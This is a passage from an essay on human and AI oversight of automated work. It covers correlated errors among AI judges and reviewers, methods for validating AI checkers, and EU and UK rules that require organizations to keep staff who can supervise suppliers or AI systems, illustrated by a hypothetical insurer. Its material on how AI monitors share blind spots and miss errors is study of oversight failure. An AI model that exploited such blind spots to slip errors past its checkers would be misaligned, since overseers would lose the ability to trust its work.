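If people add so little, a company might use other AI models as reviewers. This works best when the models make different mistakes, but several studies find that they often make the same ones.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. When a model marked a less accurate one, its marks were too high because it accepted the mistakes they shared.

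Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were right 91 to 93 percent of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean that the errors were unrelated and 1 that they were identical. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

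n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. For these three models it is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. The researchers also made ten weaker judges by giving each of five older models two different sets of instructions. With a correlation of 0.21, these ten were worth about 3.5.

For example, suppose one model does 1,000 pieces of work, another checks them, and each is wrong in 80 cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 6 cases, and the checker would catch the other 74 mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 48 cases, and the checker would catch only 32 of the 80 mistakes, or 40 percent. If each case has only two possible answers, the checker would also wrongly object to 32 correct pieces of work. Somebody would then have to work out which half of the 64 objections are right, and the 48 shared mistakes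 would go unreviewed.

Some of the overlap may come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will seem to make the same error. Hossain and colleagues altered some answers and found little effect on the correlation among the ten weaker judges, but faulty answers could matter more for models that seem to be wrong only 8 percent of the time. The researchers also adjusted for question difficulty and could not identify the cause of the overlap.

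Using a different kind of AI judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of AI judge on work that people had already graded, and found that both types made mistakes in the same places. One possible explanation is that the grading depended on unstated conventions. If so, the AI judges lacked the kind of process knowledge that leaves with experienced staff.

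Mixed groups of models have some advantages. Hossain and colleagues got about twice as much independent information by adding five weaker models to six leading ones. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly below the 93.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on their own. Carro and colleagues had panels of AI judges discuss a debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, the only judge with the right answer gave it up in 26 percent of cases, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it in 18 percent. In panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent.

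Debate didn't reliably help single AI judges either. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that fall could be due to chance. A company would have to test its checker on its own work. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples.

### Where the right answers could come from

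The researchers could measure all this because they had the right answers or experts to supply them. An organization that has lost its experts may have neither. It could hold a debate about every contract and never learn how often the winning argument was wrong. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how to validate an AI judge. Several experts first apply the standards independently to the same outputs, and senior experts resolve unclear points until the judgments agree well enough. The developers then compare the AI judge's decisions with the experts'. A company can do this only while it still has several people who know the work.

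Outside experts could reasonably supply the standard for work that many organizations do. Any commercial lawyer could mark 50 of the purchasing manager's decisions, and the accounting firm AccComp got its missing entries back from a former vendor. But outsiders don't know a company's own arrangements, such as how it has treated this supplier's draft price lists. They may also disagree with one another. Margondai and colleagues describe a test by OpenAI in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience graded work from 44 occupations without knowing whether a person or an AI had done it. The graders agreed only to a limited extent.

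A company may not need an expert who knows everything to measure how often an AI system is right. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate accuracy from specialists who can only rule answers out. Suppose a system assigns 1,000 insurance claims to five departments. For each claim, the company picks one department at random and asks its specialist whether the claim belongs there, but the specialist doesn't have to say where else it might belong. In 40 cases, the specialist rejects a claim that the system had assigned to that department. Each wrongly assigned claim had a one in five chance of reaching the specialist who would reject it, so about 200 of the 1,000 are wrong. The method still requires a competent specialist in every department, and it estimates the error rate without finding most of the errors.

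Later outcomes can also supply the standard. A flawed car part eventually breaks, as Ford found, and the warranty claim is evidence that needs no expert reviewer. But complaints tend to reveal only one kind of mistake, as they did at Michigan's unemployment agency. The supplier will object within days if the purchasing manager wrongly rejects a price rise, but has no reason to object if the manager wrongly accepts one.

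The most ambitious reply is to break the work into steps that anyone can check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a procedure that accepts a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If each check passes a false claim at most half the time, whatever happened in the earlier checks, then ten checks pass it at most

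(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

or one time in a thousand. Only a few of the checks need a human judgment. But the calculation requires a known limit for each check, and nobody knows how often a manager's reading of a notice clause would let a false claim through.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that some tasks are easier to verify than others. Software can check a mathematical proof, while open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or costly oversight. Xu and colleagues had a model divide questions into parts and pass the doubtful ones to people. On the questions the model had been least sure about, accuracy rose by 25 points for long reading passages, 18 points for very hard exam questions and 10 points for factual searches. It did not rise for detecting deception, perhaps because the model divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question of whether someone was lying. The test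 had only 191 questions from eight sources, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

Dividing a difficult task may leave some steps as hard as the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which concerns research on AI safety, argues that experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how much a piece of evidence matters. It also warns that people who treat related pieces of evidence as independent will be too confident in the overall result. For example, if ten checks all rely on the same misreading of a contract, together they provide little more evidence than one.

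The price rise divides fairly well into separate questions. A clerk can count the days and look up the index. A lawyer can judge whether the December email was valid notice, which costs far less than having a lawyer review every contract. The retired buyer or the old files might show whether the company had accepted such emails before, but somebody has to know enough about the supplier to ask.

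## Rules that require organizations to keep the competence to supervise

Most organizations are free to let their last experienced worker leave, but EU banks, British nuclear sites and organizations that use certain AI systems in the EU must keep people who can supervise what a supplier or a machine does for them. The rules differ on what those people need to know. Banking rules emphasize how to manage the supplier, nuclear regulation emphasizes the work itself, and the EU's AI Act leans toward knowledge of AI.

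### Banks that must not become empty shells

A bank can pay other companies to run its payments or administer its loans, but it still answers to regulators for both. If it outsourced everything, little would remain except a license and a board. In its 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, the European Banking Authority (EBA) calls such a bank an "empty shell" and requires banks to keep enough substance to avoid becoming one.

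Under these guidelines, the board can't delegate its responsibilities. The bank needs enough skilled staff to manage and oversee its suppliers, and must be able to make and carry out its own decisions about its critical functions. For each critical function it outsources, it must also be able to do at least one of three things within a reasonable time: move the work to another supplier, bring it back in-house, or stop the business that depends on it.

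This gives supervisors something definite to check, but a bank needs people who can do the work only if it plans to bring the work back in-house. A bank with a second supplier lined up could pass without employing anyone who has ever processed a loan. Its supplier might be overseen by a contract lawyer and an accountant who reads the monthly figures, and neither would necessarily notice that the supplier was approving the wrong loans.

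The EBA published replacement guidelines on September 18, 2026. According to Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing*, the empty-shell rule is largely unchanged, but the guidelines now cover any recurring service that supports a function, even if the bank would never have done the work itself. The 2019 guidelines remain in force for now. Legal 500's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) explains that the EBA must have the new text translated into all official EU languages before it sets a start date. Firms will then have two years to adapt their existing contracts for critical functions, according to Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026).

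The new guidelines exclude digital services, which come under an EU regulation, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, and it would usually cover a vendor's AI system. A firm remains fully responsible for whatever it runs on a vendor's technology. Its board members must keep their knowledge of technology risk up to date, including through regular training. The firm must also have a tested exit plan for services that support critical functions, and a supplementary regulation of 2024 requires it to maintain the skills, experience and knowledge to oversee contracts for these services.

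Because the rule uses the word "maintain", a firm could break it simply by letting its people leave or forget what they know. But DORA is about technology, so a board could learn a great deal about outages and cyberattacks without learning how to recognize a bad loan. Morrison Foerster adds that firms may have trouble working out which rules apply, because services increasingly combine digital and other elements. A vendor might, for example, supply both an AI system and the staff who handle the cases it can't.

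### Nuclear sites as intelligent customers

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the company that holds a site's license to be an "intelligent customer" for any contractor's work that could affect nuclear safety. The company should know what work it needs and why, specify it, supervise it, and carry out a technical review of the result before accepting it. Suppose a contractor calculates whether a crane can safely lift a container of spent fuel. The site's own engineers should notice if the calculation leaves out the effect of an earthquake, even if they couldn't produce the whole calculation themselves.

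ONR's guidance treats this as a capability of the organization, not of one employee. Inspectors can start from the site's "nuclear baseline", the company's document setting out the posts and skills it needs to stay safe. They can compare it with the people in those posts and look for jobs that depend on a single person with no successor. They can also interview staff and read their comments on contractors' reports. A file of reports that nobody ever questioned would be a bad sign, even if every report had been signed.

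The rule also applies before people leave. Condition 36 of the standard site license requires a company to maintain adequate staff and control any reorganization that could affect safety. ONR can order the company to halt such a reorganization. A manager who wants to cut the last job of its kind must therefore consider the consequences while the person doing it is still there.

The best-known failure is at Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland. In May 1998 an excavator damaged a cable and cut power to the area where the site handled nuclear fuel. Safety and environmental inspectors then audited the whole site and made 143 recommendations. Over several years of reorganization, the government had sold off part of the operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, and contractors had taken over much of the work. The inspectors concluded that these changes had weakened the Authority's management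 and technical base so badly that it was poorly placed to decommission the site, by then its main job. It relied too heavily on contractors and had too few people of its own who could judge their work.

No AI was involved at Dounreay, and the operator had other problems, including aging buildings and old waste. Inspectors already had access to the site, but the full audit came only after an accident. Still, the inspectors knew what competence to look for and could demand that the operator rebuild it.

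### The AI Act's overseers

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the company that develops a high-risk AI system and the organization that uses it. Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the user organization to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it doesn't, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

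Few ordinary business processes count as high-risk. The Act's list includes:

- hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers;
- judging whether a person is creditworthy, except to detect fraud;
- assessing risks and setting prices for people who buy life or health insurance;
- deciding on public benefits, including whether to reduce or reclaim them.

Bookkeeping, supplier payments, software maintenance and insurance claims handling are not on the list. A European agency that used AI to reclaim unemployment benefits would be covered. But Michigan's software might not be covered even in Europe, because the Act's recitals exclude programs that only carry out rules written by people.

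A 2026 amendment postponed these duties until December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The EU AI Act doesn't define the "necessary competence" it requires of overseers. One recital singles out AI literacy, which suggests that a person who understands the system's weaknesses might qualify without having done the work. Article 26 also lets organizations decide how to arrange their own resources for oversight. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts and take regular tests, but nothing comparable applies to the overseer of an AI system.

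Suppose a bank appoints an experienced loan officer as overseer in December 2027. In 2035 she is still in the role but has not assessed an application herself for eight years. The bank's lawyers could argue that it assigned a competent, trained person, as Article 26 requires. A regulator could reply that the duty lasts as long as the system is in use, so she has to remain competent for that long. The regulator's reading seems better, since oversight by someone who can no longer judge a loan would defeat the purpose of Article 14. But the regulator would need to show that she was no longer competent, and the Act provides no test for this.

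Lawmakers would have had trouble choosing a minimum amount of practice. Margondai and colleagues point out that the Polish colonoscopy study, the most discussed field evidence of skill loss from AI, covered only 19 doctors, and that some of its other measures of detection did not fall significantly. Studies like this can't show whether a loan officer needs five unaided cases a month or fifty. A regulator could still require an annual test, which would measure competence directly.

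### An insurer with no claims handlers

A hypothetical insurer sells home and motor policies in the EU and receives 60,000 claims a year. A vendor's AI decides all of them. The last employee who had handled claims by hand left in March. The insurer still has a manager for the vendor's contract, a data analyst and a compliance officer.

Only some of these rules, including DORA, legally apply to the insurer. The EBA's guidelines are for banks and certain other financial firms, but EU insurance law has its own outsourcing rules, which also leave the insurer fully responsible. The nuclear rules don't apply, and Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act probably don't either, because claims handling isn't on the Act's list. The table shows what each approach would require if it covered the insurer.

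| Approach | What the insurer would need | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Empty-shell rule | Skilled staff to oversee the vendor, and a way to move, take back or stop the work | A senior person in charge, records of the insurer overruling the vendor, an agreement with a second claims firm |
| DORA | A board that understands technology risk, in-house skills to oversee the contract, an exit plan | Training records, relevant experience among staff, the results of an exit rehearsal |
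| Intelligent customer | Staff who can specify how to decide a claim and judge whether the vendor does so | The insurer's own claims standards, vendor decisions that staff rejected with good reasons, an assessment made before March |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support, and a system they can override | Job descriptions, training records, a log of overrides |

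The insurer could probably produce most of this evidence for every approach except the intelligent-customer rule. How much that matters depends on what goes wrong. Suppose 6,000 of the claims concern water damage, and the share that the AI refuses rises from 8 to 12 percent, or 240 more refusals a year. The contract manager sees that the vendor is still answering nearly every claim within two days. The analyst notices the jump, which is the kind of anomaly Article 14 addresses, and has the authority to stop the system. But the analyst can't tell whether the AI is making mistakes or correctly applying a new policy wording. A former claims handler might open ten of the files and see that the AI is treating burst pipes as slow leaks, which the policy doesn't cover.

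If the insurer stopped the system, it would need about 55 handlers to take the work back, assuming each settles five claims a day and works 220 days a year, and it has none. It could stop selling policies, but it would still have to pay claims on those it had already sold. Its exit plan therefore depends on another vendor, and a rehearsal should establish whether that vendor has people who can handle claims or only a different AI.

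To meet the nuclear standard, the insurer would have to rebuild some process knowledge. It could bring back the former handler part-time, or hire one from a competitor, to write down how the company decides difficult claims and train two employees on real cases without the AI. The handler could then plant known errors among 50 old claims and see how many the two employees find. A certificate from a one-day course on AI would be much easier to obtain, but it wouldn't show that an employee can judge a claim for a burst pipe.

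### Answering for a decision without understanding it

The person formally accountable for a process may be unable to explain its decisions. In *The three-year test*, Shabad (2026) argues that an audit trail doesn't solve this, because it can record every input and output without showing that anyone understood them. He proposes asking whether a senior leader could defend a significant decision from three years ago under hostile questioning, without preparation or documents.

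His main example is Danske Bank, the subject of a money-laundering scandal in 2018. The Danish financial regulator found that the bank had not documented its decision-making well enough, so its directors could not answer some of the regulator's questions and instead referred to the need for further internal investigations. Shabad reads this as a failure of understanding. It may have been, but the case does not concern automation, and the regulator's complaint is at least as good an argument for keeping better records.

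Forbidding documents also makes the test partly a test of memory. A fairer version would give the insurer's claims director the complete file on a claim the AI refused three years ago and ask her why the refusal was right. If she can only describe which steps the software followed, nobody at the company is really answering for the decision. Shabad also advises boards to treat the departure of an experienced employee as a governance matter and to ask what knowledge is leaving. This is close to what Condition 36 already requires of nuclear sites, but without a regulator who can stop the change.

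### Whether people can do what the rules ask

A more basic objection is that competent overseers may fail too. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight these policies call for. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't tell how reliable a particular output is.

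He also argued that such policies do harm because they make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to be watching. Michigan later reversed many of the fraud findings that involved staff, so adding a person had not been enough to prevent errors.

Green would instead require an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Michigan's agency, for example, might have had to run its questionnaire on several hundred old cases and show that its staff could recognize the honest claimants. If the staff had contacted employers for the weekly wages, they would probably have discovered the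 averaging problem before anyone lost a tax refund.

One reply is that oversight fails because organizations design it badly. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing the work so that nobody has to catch everything. In a hospital, a senior radiologist might audit individual diagnoses while a safety officer watches for gradual changes in the AI's performance and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have it retrained. Each of them needs enough understanding to see when to intervene and enough control to do it. The hospital in this example still has a senior radiologist, but the insurer has no equivalent expert. Gaube and colleagues also concede that researchers don't yet understand what makes oversight effective, and they cite Green's point that people may sometimes be unable to provide it. They warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion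 of control. The remaining disagreement is fairly narrow and mainly concerns whether an organization should have to prove that its oversight works before it uses the system.

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, which supports Green. Margondai and colleagues caution that most of these experiments used fairly simple systems that predate today's leading models, and that the results varied enormously between experiments. The review also found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI. This finding is a good argument for rules that preserve process knowledge, but a weaker one for tasks at which AI now outperforms the experts.

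Besides keeping decisions accurate, an overseer has to stop a failing system, find another way to pay the claims, and decide what the company owes when a new kind of damage appears. The experiments mostly measured whether people chose the right answer, so they provide little evidence about these other tasks.

Green's requirement would help the insurer most if the company had to repeat the proof. In the first year, its overseers might include several former claims handlers who could find the planted errors. Five years later, if they had left, the same test could give a very different result. The proof also needs to compare the supervised system with the process it would replace, because claims handlers made mistakes before there was any AI. If the insurer could adopt only a perfectly supervised system, it might reject an imperfect one that was still better than its existing process.

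### Outside experts from a shrinking pool

Small firms may find it cheaper to share expertise. The EBA's 2019 guidelines allow banks that use the same supplier to audit it together and to rely partly on certificates from independent assessors, but for critical functions a bank should not rely on certificates alone over time. When a service is technically complex, both the guidelines and DORA require firms to verify that auditors have the right skills.

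This last requirement is hard for a firm with no experts to meet, because the firm may not know what to ask an auditor. An auditor could confirm that the insurer's vendor follows its written procedure for every claim without noticing that the procedure misclassifies burst pipes. The insurer could ask how many of the audit team have handled claims, and how recently. It could also test the auditor on a few old claims that courts have already decided.

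Auditors have to learn the work somewhere too, and many of them learned it at the kind of company they now audit. Suppose insurers in one country used to train 100 claims handlers a year, each of whom stayed in the field for 20 years. The country would have 2,000 of them. If the insurers now train only five a year, then after t years, for t up to 20, the number left is

2,000 − 95 × t

After ten years there would still be 1,050 experts, and any single insurer could probably hire one easily. After 20 years there would be 100. Even the ten-year figure is too optimistic, because most of those 1,050 people would have spent the decade reviewing AI decisions or doing something else. Each insurer can truthfully tell its regulator that outside experts are available, even though insurers are collectively using up the supply.

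An industry body could slow this down by handling some real claims without AI. If 30 insurers each sent it 100 randomly chosen claims a month, it would need about 33 handlers at five claims a day, or roughly one for each insurer. The handlers would stay in practice and could train beginners, and comparing their decisions with the AI's would give each member an estimate of its own error rate. But the handlers would know less about each company's policies and past exceptions than its former staff did, and insurers would be tempted to stay out and hire handlers that the others had paid to train. A regulator could prevent that by making membership a condition of automating claims, but none of the rules in the table requires anything like it.
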